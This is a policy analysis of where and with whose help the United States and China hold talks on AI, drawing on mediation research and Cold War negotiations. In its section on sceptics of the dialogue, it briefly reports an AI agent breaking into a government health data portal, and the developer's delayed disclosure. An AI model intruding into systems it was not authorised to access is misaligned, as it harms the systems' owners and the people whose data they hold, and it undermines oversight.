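# Venues and Mediators for United States–China Talks on AI

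## What a host and a mediator do in talks between rivals

When two rival governments negotiate, they first have to settle where to meet and whether to involve anyone else. They can meet in one of their own countries or in a third country. They can talk alone or accept outside help, which can range from a guarded conference room to a draft treaty. The United States and China have faced these choices over artificial intelligence (AI) since 2024, when their officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a direct dialogue on AI and to meet by November.

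No venue or mediator can make unwilling governments agree. United Nations (2012) guidance for mediators calls the parties' political will the determining factor. But a well-chosen venue or mediator can remove some of rivals' reasons for not talking.

### Five roles for a third party

The host is the least involved outsider. It is the state or institution that provides the place, entry, security and services, and it has no say in the substance of the talks. In the 1970s, Switzerland hosted part of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, which brought the two Cold War blocs together. Geneva is a practical venue because almost every country already has a diplomatic mission there, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Good offices* (2026).

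A third party lends its "good offices" when it helps bring rivals into contact without proposing terms. One example in a United Nations handbook on the peaceful settlement of disputes is Switzerland's help in 1960–62 in the conflict between France and the Algerians. The third party may volunteer or wait to be asked, but all the rivals must accept its help.

A go-between carries messages between rivals who are not meeting directly. Switzerland has represented American interests in Iran since 1980, and *Switzerland's good offices* (2025), from a Swiss ministry, calls this kind of work a "postman service." It takes discipline, because a go-between can easily change a spoken message while passing it on. One interviewee told Swissinfo that "nothing of me should be in the message."

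A mediator takes part in the substance of the talks by proposing terms, supplying information or offering inducements. In January 1979, Chile and Argentina accepted Cardinal Antonio Samoré as mediator in their dispute over the Beagle Channel. The most demanding role is guarantor, a third party that commits itself to ensuring that an agreement holds after it is signed. NATO took this role in Bosnia after the Dayton agreement of 1995 by deploying troops.

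Diplomats do not use the terms "good offices" and "mediation" consistently. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 treat them as interchangeable. The Pact of Bogotá, a 1948 treaty among American states, distinguishes them. Under the Pact, a state providing good offices brings the rivals together but takes no further action once they have resumed direct negotiations, though it may attend if they agree. The Swiss government uses "good offices" to cover hosting, carrying messages and mediation. *Good Offices, Mediation and Convening Authority*, by UNU-CPR, a research centre of the United Nations University, notes that no single definition is internationally recognised. Readers can therefore infer little about what a country would do from a news report that it has "offered its good offices".

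Roles also change during talks. In 1962 the UN secretary-general, U Thant, asked the American diplomat Ellsworth Bunker to moderate secret talks on West New Guinea, which the Netherlands and Indonesia both claimed. The talks were meant only to draft an agenda for formal negotiations, but Bunker came to think they needed to work out the agreement itself. A government that accepts a mediator for a limited role may find the mediator seeking a larger one some months later, which is a good reason to write the role down at the start.

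Mediators also differ in how forcefully they intervene. *Dispute or Mediator?* (Pospieszna and Schneider, 2017), a study of civil wars, uses a three-step scale. Some mediators only help the parties communicate. Others control the conditions under which the parties meet. "Directive" mediators shape the outcome with promises and threats, which requires resources that the parties care about. It is hard to name a third country with that kind of leverage over both the United States and China, so directive mediation is close to unavailable for talks on AI.

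### Official, semi-official and unofficial talks

Much also depends on who takes part. Official talks, or Track 1, are between people who speak for their governments. Semi-official talks, or Track 1.5, bring together outside experts and officials attending in a private capacity. Unofficial talks, or Track 2, are between experts and former officials, who cannot commit their governments. An organisation that invites the participants and runs a semi-official or unofficial dialogue is called its convenor.

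Official talks are stiff because only they can bind a government, so anything a delegate says may count as policy. In semi-official talks, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, officials can go beyond their talking points and suggest an idea to see how the other side reacts. The same group can keep meeting if official talks break down. Participants in unofficial talks usually know their government's position but do not have to defend it, and the same people may meet for years, which builds some trust among them.

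Nothing that unofficial and semi-official groups work out has any effect until somebody takes it to a government, by confidential briefing or memo, and the government acts on it. The Oslo Accords of 1993 between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as unofficial talks but had become official by the time the two sides finished. The institute's contributors practise this kind of diplomacy themselves, and they name breakthroughs without counting the dialogues that led nowhere, so their examples show that such talks can succeed but not how often they do.

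People use the term "back channel" for both unofficial and semi-official talks. It is more useful in a narrower sense, for a secret line of contact that bypasses the usual diplomatic offices. The people on a back channel may well speak for their leaders, while professors meeting in unofficial talks do not.

### What a third place or party is supposed to solve

*Your Place or Mine?* (Salacuse, 2013) treats the choice of site as a tactical decision that can affect both the process and the result of a negotiation. *Negotiation Logistics*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, reports research by Graham Brown and Markus Baer in which people who negotiated in a space they felt was theirs often gained a psychological advantage. The advantage disappeared when the visitors had raised their own confidence beforehand, for example by recalling past successes. Traveling to the other side also signals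 goodwill and teaches visitors how the other side works. A neutral site reduces the pressure but gives up that chance to learn. All this is advice for business negotiators, and a delegation with instructions from its capital is probably less affected by the setting.

Who visits whom remains an issue between Washington and Beijing, but the two presidents have so far handled it without a third country. They met in Beijing in May 2026 and at the White House in September, according to *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, when Donald Trump came for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Such a summit gives a leader a reason to visit a rival's country that is unrelated to the rival. The arrangement has limits, since an analyst cited in Fortune's *Trump and Xi may meet 4 times in the next 8 months* (2026) said Xi Jinping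 is not very fond of travel.

Rivals may also fear that agreeing to talk will make them look weak. According to a secretary-general quoted in the United Nations handbook, each party "must feel that it will not incur a disadvantage" by responding to an offer of help. An outsider's invitation eases this fear because both sides can accept it without either having to ask the other. The fear hardly seems to trouble American and Chinese leaders at present. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described hand-holding and a brief hug in front of the cameras. The fear may matter more for a narrow subject such as limits on AI systems, where domestic critics can present willingness to discuss a limit as a concession.

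Secrecy is another reason to meet in a third country. In the United Nations account, informality and confidentiality are the main procedural requirements of mediation, and a quiet house abroad can provide both. But the American and Chinese governments have embassies in each other's capitals, which give them other ways to meet secretly, so they only occasionally need a third country for this purpose.

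Distrust is harder to deal with, and it plainly exists here, since Ng reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls were still open after the Shenzhen meeting. A host can do almost nothing about distrust, but a mediator perhaps can. *It takes three to tango*, an article in behavioural law and economics, argues that biases keep states from entering negotiations and from settling once they have begun, and that a mediator can offset some of these biases. Researchers have also used formal models to study when rivals should believe what a mediator tells them. A guarantor addresses distrust most directly, but someone would have to find one that could hold two great powers to their word.

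The last problem is a lack of any relations. States that have broken off contact need someone to carry messages and look after their citizens, and as of February 2026 Switzerland held eight mandates of this kind. The United States and China still have embassies, their officials meet often, and their presidents have met three times in seven months, so a go-between would add little to the channels they already have. One would be more useful if a crisis shut those channels down, but governments cannot easily improvise a messenger during a crisis.

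The main reasons to hold United States–China talks on AI in a third country are therefore travel and appearances, which a host can handle without mediating. The argument for adding a mediator is that the two governments distrust each other. That argument needs much better evidence, because they would be letting an outsider into the substance of the talks.

### Why a host's success is hard to measure

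When governments and cities call talks "successful", they can mean that the meeting took place, that the parties reached an agreement, or that the agreement held. Talks can succeed in one sense and not in another. After the Shenzhen meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that the two sides had agreed to map out an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". The meeting took place, but the two sides agreed only to draw up a plan, and nobody can yet tell whether that agreement will hold.

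The first outcome matters. Brookings' *What awaits the next Trump-Xi meeting*, written before an earlier summit, argues that American policymakers look for specific results, while Beijing values the meeting itself most because it signals that relations are stable. On that view, a host that only brings the two delegations together has already given the Chinese side what it came for.

The three outcomes also seem to have different causes. *Mediated War and Civil War* summarises the work of the political scientist Barbara Walter, who divided the ending of civil wars into negotiation, agreement and implementation. She found that mediation mattered only for reaching agreement, and that implementation depended on whether third parties had committed to securing the peace. Civil wars differ greatly from talks on AI, where neither side has to disarm in front of the other, but a good record at one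 stage is no evidence about the next.

Pospieszna and Schneider observe that mediators tend to blame the conflict when they fail and credit their own skill when they succeed. In September 1992 the American secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, said that outsiders could do nothing about Bosnia until the parties there decided to stop killing each other. After the Dayton peace agreement, President Clinton said of the American role, "Without us, the hard-won peace would be lost." The documents rarely settle such claims, because parties and mediators are often reluctant, even afterwards, to put more than generalities on record.

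Even with full records, a deeper problem would remain. Easy and hard talks go to different hosts, which gives a false impression of what each host contributes. This is called a selection effect. In an invented example, two cities, Lakeside and Harbourtown, each host 50 rounds of talks. Lakeside gets 40 easy rounds, in which the governments had nearly agreed before they arrived, and 10 hard ones. Harbourtown gets 10 easy rounds and 40 hard ones. In Lakeside, 80% of easy rounds and 20% of hard rounds end in agreement. Harbourtown is the better host, with 90% and 30%. But Lakeside has the higher overall rate, 68% compared with 42%, because it gets more of the easy rounds.

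| Agreements reached | Easy rounds | Hard rounds | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakeside | 32 of 40 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Harbourtown | 9 of 10 (90%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |

Harbourtown does better with both kinds of talks, but anyone who looks only at the last column will send the next round to Lakeside. If Harbourtown had made no difference to the outcomes, its total would have been 16 of 50, and the mix of cases would have explained the whole gap between the cities.

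Gartner and Bercovitch argue in *Overcoming obstacles to peace* that mediation makes a settlement more likely to last, but that mediators get the tough cases, whose settlements tend to be short-lived. A simple count can't separate these two effects. In Gartner's *The influence of directive strategies on settlement duration*, a standard analysis shows no effect of forceful mediation on how long settlements last, a result that Gartner calls misleading for the same reason. Outsiders also choose whether to mediate, and Beber (2012) argues in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* that the potential mediators most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to become its mediators. Pospieszna and Schneider suggest that parties that only want to buy time will propose a weak mediator, whose mission is bound to fail.

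Pospieszna and Schneider studied civil wars from 1945 to 2004 and tried to correct for selection by estimating which conflicts get a mediator. They found that the location of the mediation did not systematically raise the chance of an agreement. Mediation that the warring parties proposed did better than mediation that an outsider initiated. The finding on location is a reason to doubt that some cities make agreement more likely, but it concerns civil wars and signed agreements, and it doesn't show whether location affects the chance that a meeting happens at all.

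The United States and China have held far too few official talks on AI for statistics of this kind. An observer can instead ask, for each case, how close the two governments were before they chose the venue, and whether they would have met without it.

### The order of the decisions

When choosing where to hold a round of talks, it is best to decide first whether the parties need to leave home ground, because governments content to take turns hosting do not need a third country. If they do leave, the next choice is the city. After that comes the question of whether the third party should do more than host, and which state, international organisation or private convenor could do it. Practical arrangements such as visas, security and communications follow, and they can rule out a place that otherwise seems ideal. The remaining candidates can then be compared side by side.

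## Where the two governments have discussed AI since 2024

Between May 2024 and November 2026, American and Chinese leaders or officials discussed AI in Geneva, Lima, Beijing, New York, Washington and Shenzhen. The Geneva meeting was the only one held in a third country specifically to discuss AI. The two presidents discussed it in Lima while attending an Asia-Pacific summit. All the 2026 meetings took place in the United States or China, either during a presidential visit or in trade talks just before one, and AI was one item among many.

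### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023. Their officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme from China's state broadcaster. Neither government seems to have explained publicly why it chose Geneva. The presidents had already agreed to the talks, so Geneva did not bring the two governments together.

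The delegations were badly matched. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. China's science, planning, internet and industry agencies had only supporting roles.

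Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* traces the mismatch to different aims. Beijing seemed to view AI much as it had viewed climate talks, as an area where cooperation could steady the whole relationship. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. If that is right, each government sent the people who suited its own purpose, and asking both to send engineers would not have solved the problem. Accounts of the agenda also differ. Brookings describes a meeting about military uses of AI, while CCTV News lists AI's risks and global governance as the topics.

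The meeting produced little, and there was no second round. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), an assessment from Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, describes the outcomes as "modest".

The clearest result of 2024 came in Lima in November, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also endorsed a prudent and responsible approach to military AI. The Asia Society, writing before the new dialogue began, considered the nuclear statement the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The statement set out a principle but no way to check whether either side kept to it. The officials' talks in Geneva may have helped lead to it, but the published accounts do not establish that.

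Neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post that Center had filled outlasted the Biden administration. The Asia Society attributes the channel's end mainly to how it was staffed. One person who urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue found the team's attitude "far more laissez-faire", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). More than two years passed without official AI talks, which Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called remarkable given how fast the technology was moving. A different host city would have done little to restart the talks.

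### Beijing, May 2026

The Trump administration changed its mind in the weeks before the president's state visit to Beijing in May 2026. Mythos, a powerful new model from the American company Anthropic, had alarmed both governments, and officials quietly explored reviving talks on an emergency channel. A senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a line of communication for AI like those it already had in other fields.

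In Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun then called on the two leading AI powers to work together, on 19 May. In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety, and that they could have a "wholesome" dialogue because the United States was "in the lead". That is a fragile basis for a long-running dialogue, since the lead could shrink.

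By July, plans for a first session were public. Bessent would lead the American side at a meeting in September, before Xi's visit to the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, which cited Reuters. Trump and Xi had agreed to talk about AI four months before the officials met, and the officials used an existing forum.

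### New York and Washington, September 2026

That forum was the trade consultation channel, a series of economic and trade talks that the two governments began in May 2025. The eighth round was in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit, and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation. The round included a session on AI, which China's commerce ministry described as the first under the channel, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It also covered tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier deal from Kuala Lumpur.

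Berkowitz reported that Bessent concentrated on creating a channel for AI incidents. The American side proposed an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). A person involved on the Chinese side said that time had been very tight and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster.

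Xi then met Trump at the White House on 24 September. Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In the Chinese account, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology. Two days later the governments announced the AI dialogue and the incident channel. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

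The two governments published separate texts. The Chinese wording below comes from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
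| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |

The difference in names is smaller than it looks, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and on 29 September he signed an order directing the American government to do the same. The term usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities, and a channel limited to such systems would not cover most of today's failures. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to the term, but the Chinese text does not use it.

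Both governments referred to the "next" meeting of a dialogue they were only then establishing, so they apparently count the New York session as the first. The dates they gave also differ slightly, since a meeting in October would have fit the White House wording but not the Chinese wording.

The two governments disagree more seriously about what the dialogue might lead to. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two days after the announcement, Guo said that China wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI, with the bilateral dialogue alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian wanted the November talks to help bring more countries' voices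 into the discussion. An American delegation under instructions to avoid global governance could not easily accept that, and would probably be wary of a venue or convenor that made the dialogue look like part of a UN process.

### What the incident channel still lacks

Neither government has publicly explained how the incident channel would work. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz found it unclear what each side would tell the other. By mid-November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

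Yuyuan Tantian said the two sides would need to agree on which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, which events to report, how quickly to report them, and what information to share. It also called for consequences when a government fails to report. That demand will be hard to meet, because each government would have to prove that the other knew about an incident and did not report it.

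If an AI system used by one country's navy misidentified a ship, the warning could now go through either the AI channel or the armed forces because of the new military memorandum. Officials will want to know which one to use before such an incident happens.

It is also uncertain whether the channel is working yet. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News around the start of October that, as far as he knew, it was already running. But on 10 November Bessent spoke only of an agreement to establish it. Bessent was better placed to know, although a basic contact line could exist while officials still negotiated the rules for using it.

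### Shenzhen, and the session due in November

Before the presidents met again, Bessent told an audience in New York that their Shenzhen meeting would advance the AI dialogue. The dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent also expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release.

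The meeting on 19 November lasted about an hour. The presidents agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not discussed a specific definition. In September, he had been reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing the American lead. His position may have changed less than this suggests, because in Shenzhen he also rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Both positions would be compatible with a few limits agreed between the two governments.

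The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent was more specific, counting an agreement on military AI among the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement's scope in different ways. At one point he said humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. At another he said AI would not be autonomous for "major military actions" and no "major military operation" would begin without a human.

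These are very different commitments. The first would cover a missile defence system that picks its own targets in seconds, while the second might apply only to the decision to start a campaign. Either would go further than the Lima statement, which concerned nuclear weapons. Bessent was speaking in a television interview and cited no joint text, so it would be unwise to assume China has accepted the broader version.

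Both governments had promised a session of the AI dialogue for November. EconoTimes still described the talks as due on 17 November, but English-language reporting up to early December does not show that a separate session took place. Officials may have met without announcing it, or only Chinese media may have covered the meeting. The governments may also regard the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, which would fit Bessent's remark that it would advance the dialogue. But the presidents, who also had trade, Iran and farm exports to discuss, could not have settled how to classify AI risks in an hour. If there was no other meeting, the work that the negotiators put off in September has still not been done.

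The presidents expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit at Trump's golf club in Miami. Their main remaining business appears to be the planned tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which Ng reported runs until 10 January 2027. The reported plans do not include a session of the AI dialogue. The two presidents could still discuss AI, but the G20 itself is unlikely to, since the United States has asked the group not to govern the technology.

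### The trade channel as a home for AI

The best argument for adding AI to the trade talks is that the trade negotiators can get decisions made. He Lifeng is a vice premier, and Bessent was with Trump in Beijing and Shenzhen. The American side proposed an alert system one weekend in September, and by the next weekend both governments had announced an incident channel. The specialists who met in Geneva produced no comparable result.

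That comparison makes the trade channel look somewhat more effective than it was. The trade negotiators had an easier task than the Geneva delegations because, by September 2026, the presidents had already agreed in principle to talk and the alarm over Mythos had given them a reason to act. The selection effect that complicates comparisons between host cities also applies to government departments.

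The channel has also met regularly. It held eight rounds between May 2025 and September 2026, about one every two months, whereas the Geneva dialogue met once. But AI has not clearly benefited from this. Ng reported that the new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, while there is no public record of a separate AI session that month.

Trade officials may find other subjects easier than AI. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was straightforward compared with AI and chip controls, and that both sides might want to begin with something easy. In a forum that covers all of these, discussion of soybeans can displace discussion of AI.

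The more obvious danger is bargaining over chips. China wants better access to American AI chips, and the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent had publicly disagreed with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over such restrictions, and in an interview on 20 November he answered questions about both chip licences and human control of weapons. When one official handles both subjects, the other side has a reason to link them. China could hold back on incident warnings until it gets chips, or the United States could offer chips in exchange for safety promises it cannot check. Brookings lists the dialogue's relationship to chip controls among the questions the governments still need to address.

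There is no public evidence that either government has made such a trade. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. But the risk will grow as the truce approaches its January deadline. If the trade talks break down, the AI talks could stop too.

The shortage of specialists is a less dramatic but perhaps more immediate problem. Deciding when a model is out of control, or comparing methods of testing models before release, requires people who do that work, and finance and trade ministries employ few of them. In Geneva, one side brought technical experts and the other brought diplomats. A round of trade talks could easily bring together two senior politicians with no technical experts on either side.

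The governments should probably keep the link to Bessent and He for decisions and give the technical work to a separate group with its own meeting schedule. The working group on agriculture that the Board of Trade is setting up is a model for this. The incident channel should be even more separate from trade, since its warnings have to get through even when tariff talks have collapsed.

### Sceptics of the dialogue and their critics

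Some sceptics accept the dialogue but want to keep it limited. Kratsios said that the United States was committed to diplomacy on AI, but in the same message rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Bessent, the treasury secretary, promotes the dialogue but warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. He also argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which attackers were already using, was for American laboratories to stay ahead. On this view, safety depends mostly on keeping that lead, and talks can at most prevent an accident.

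Other sceptics doubt that the talks will achieve much. Before the September session, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought it unlikely to solve any major problem and hoped at most for agreement on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. The Washington summit brought no major breakthrough. The sceptics' best evidence is the Geneva talks. They can also point to the possibility that Beijing values the dialogue mainly for the stability it signals, in which case it could continue for years and satisfy Beijing without making any AI system safer.

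Their critics reply that cooperation can be useful without trust or a grand agreement. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. A Tsinghua scholar whose views appear in aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI safety, agrees with the sceptics that a "sweeping cooperation framework" is unrealistic. The scholar proposes narrower work, such as exercises on AI risks, shared terminology and a way to communicate about incidents, because one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

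In one example of the danger, which CCTV News took from CNN, an American patrol prepared to board a merchant ship after an intelligence analyst's chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer checked the report just in time. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, told CCTV News that the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted it, and that no country wants AI to take over. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability more durable.

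The critics have the better case on incident warnings. A warning requires no global regulator, and a country can send one without giving up its lead. The sceptics' doubts about results are harder to answer, because a government would have to notice an embarrassing failure and then admit it to its main rival. In June 2026 an agent built by OpenAI broke into an Australian government health data portal. CCTV News reported that the company did not discover this until August and told Australia, a friendly government, only on 10 September.

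## Home ground or a third country: United States–China practice since 1955

Tufts Magazine's *My Place or Yours?*, a column for business negotiators, lists four options for a meeting: your place, the other side's place, somewhere else, or a phone or video call. The United States and China have used all four since the 1950s. At first they had little choice, because they had no diplomatic relations and neither would receive the other's envoys at home. More recently they have been free to choose, and have moved between third countries and home ground as relations worsened and improved.

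### Geneva, 1955–1957

The two governments first needed to talk about detained citizens. China had imprisoned about 40 Americans for espionage and economic crimes, and the United States was stopping roughly 175 Chinese scientists and students from going home (Xia 2021, *Negotiating the Return of Civilians*). In May 1954 both governments had delegations at an international conference in Geneva. The Americans asked a British diplomat to raise the prisoners' cases with the Chinese, and Premier Zhou Enlai saw a chance for wider contact. American and Chinese officials met four times that June, and consular officials kept meeting in Geneva for another year.

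The ambassadors met in Geneva because the two countries were already holding talks there. In July 1955, after months of tension over islands held by Taiwan, Washington proposed raising those talks to ambassadorial level and widening the agenda. A State Department history counts 136 ambassadorial meetings in all, 73 of them in Geneva between August 1955 and December 1957. U. Alexis Johnson, the American ambassador to Czechoslovakia, represented the United States there, and Wang Bingnan, the Chinese ambassador to Poland, represented China.

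They reached their only agreement on 10 September 1955, after 40 days and fourteen meetings. Each government recognised that the other's civilians were entitled to go home, and Britain and India were to help them do so. The subject was narrow, and each side held people the other wanted back. China had also released eleven captured American airmen the day before the talks opened. These circumstances probably explain the agreement better than anything about Geneva.

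Even this agreement worked badly. Zielony (2023), in *Rozmowy ambasadorów ChRL i Stanów Zjednoczonych w Warszawie (1958-1970)*, describes repeated accusations. The Americans objected that China was still holding their citizens as criminals. China demanded the return of all its nationals, though many did not want to leave the United States.

The talks stalled on everything else. China wanted an end to the American trade embargo and a meeting of foreign ministers. The United States wanted both sides to renounce force first, which China took as interference over Taiwan. After 55 meetings, Time magazine described a fixed routine in which Johnson asked about imprisoned Americans and Wang accused the United States of holding Chinese. The ambassadors met two or three times a week at first, but once a month by 1957.

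The Geneva talks ended in a dispute over diplomatic rank. The United States moved Johnson to Bangkok in late 1957 and proposed continuing with a more junior diplomat, but China refused to meet anyone below an ambassador.

### Warsaw, 1958–1970

By June 1958 the State Department was considering a move to Warsaw. Wang already lived there, and if Washington chose its ambassador to Poland as its representative, China would get the rank it wanted and neither man would have to travel. But the plan leaked before Washington had proposed it to Beijing, and on 30 June China demanded that Washington name a new ambassador within 15 days. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Americans then delayed their approach because of the ultimatum. They named Ambassador Jacob Beam in late July. In August China began a heavy bombardment of islands held by Taiwan, and the talks resumed only on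 15 September, three weeks into the crisis.

Two days before that meeting, the embassies were still arguing about where to hold it. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* describes a morning of messages and phone calls. Beam proposed the Swiss embassy as neutral ground, while Wang proposed the Chinese embassy, alternating with the American one. The Americans called that impossible, presumably because visiting the embassy of a government they did not recognise would look like recognition. Wang rejected the Swiss embassy and suggested asking the Polish government for a building.

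Secretary of State John Foster Dulles settled the matter within hours. He thought the location mattered little, and doubted that the United States would get much support if the talks broke down because it refused to rotate. The ambassadors met in the Myślewicki Palace, a small royal residence in a Warsaw park.

Poland was an odd choice as neutral ground. It was a communist state that had been among the first to recognise the People's Republic, and its newspapers took China's side. According to Zielony, both delegations feared that the Polish security service had bugged the palace, so they wrote down their most important points instead of saying them aloud. Searches in the archive of Poland's Institute of National Remembrance have found no sign that the service listened to the talks. But the service did open a file on Beam in August 1957, and searching one archive cannot rule out that the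 talks were bugged.

Fear of eavesdropping affected the talks whether or not anyone was listening. In February 1959 Beam wanted to talk informally with Wang. He thought this unfeasible inside any building in Warsaw, so he suggested a picnic in the country. Washington rejected the idea because, as Martin explained to him in *Letter From the Director of the Office of Chinese Affairs*, a friendly lunch would weaken the indignation that American negotiators were showing over the prisoners.

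The ambassadors met 63 times in Warsaw in eleven years and reached no further agreement. By December 1969 the Americans had changed their minds about meeting in the embassies. A note to Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, which dealt with a new approach to the Chinese, records that Ambassador Walter Stoessel proposed alternating between the embassies instead of using a "neutral" Polish building, and said that the United States was open to another city. Time described Stoessel's arrival at the Chinese embassy for one meeting, and the next, on 20 February 1970, was at the American embassy. The United States still did not recognise the People's Republic, but it now accepted the arrangement that Wang had proposed in 1958.

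That February meeting was the last. Stoessel telegraphed the State Department afterwards that the Chinese were prepared to meet again to discuss a higher-level meeting. China called off the session planned for May. A State Department note quotes an assessment that Beijing wanted to avoid being seen talking to the Americans, given its relations with Moscow and Hanoi.

By then President Nixon had also lost patience with how many people knew about the Warsaw talks. The State Department had kept its posts in Tokyo, Taipei, Moscow and Hong Kong informed and had briefed at least eight governments. Kissinger complained that word had gone to "half the embassies in the whole world". Washington had chosen whom to inform, so the choice of venue did not cause this problem. For the secret exchanges that followed, Nixon relied mainly on Pakistan to carry messages.

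### What the ambassadors' talks were good for

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Sino-U.S. Ambassadorial Talks* describes the talks as no more than a channel for keeping some contact and exchanging some views. Kissinger thought they had achieved nothing measurable and that the breakthrough came from bypassing them. Zielony argues instead that the talks helped each side understand the other's intentions and probably calmed the Taiwan crises.

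An episode in 1962 supports Zielony. China was building up forces opposite Taiwan, and each side had reason to fear an attack. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from that June records an American official telling a Soviet contact that Taiwan's government had promised not to attack without American agreement. The ambassador in Warsaw was to tell Wang the same thing that Saturday. In a 1963 telegram in the State Department records, the ambassador reminded Wang that he had given him such an assurance. The message could be useful to China without a signed agreement, as long as it came from someone who spoke for Washington.

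In 1955 the public expected a conference that would end with a result, but *Telegram From Ambassador U. Alexis Johnson to the Department of State* suggested moving gradually towards an open-ended contact that either side could use on request. Dulles, too, wanted Johnson to keep the talks going as long as possible. By that standard they did fairly well. Their worst failure was in August 1958, when the bombardment began and the channel had already been closed for eight months over a diplomat's rank.

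The State Department had to write instructions for each meeting. The Diplomat's *Back to Diplomacy* (2022) credits this work with making officials study Chinese foreign policy and look for new ways to engage Beijing. Regular talks in any city would have had the same benefit.

This history is good evidence for keeping a standing channel, but weak evidence for meeting in a third country. The ambassadors met abroad because they could not meet at home. They did have a choice of room in Warsaw, and the neutral one left both sides worried about the host.

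### After Anchorage, 2021–2024

The Biden administration wanted its first high-level meeting with Chinese officials to take place in the United States. In March 2021, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan received Yang Jiechi and Wang Yi in Anchorage, Alaska. The opening remarks, which should have taken a few minutes, turned into an argument of more than an hour in front of the cameras about human rights, Taiwan and American democracy.

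Part of the quarrel was about hospitality. The United States had announced sanctions over Hong Kong just before the Chinese delegation set out, and Wang said this was no way to welcome guests. The sanctions would have angered China wherever the talks were held, but with the United States as host they were also an insult to a guest. The home setting also gave both delegations an audience they could not risk disappointing.

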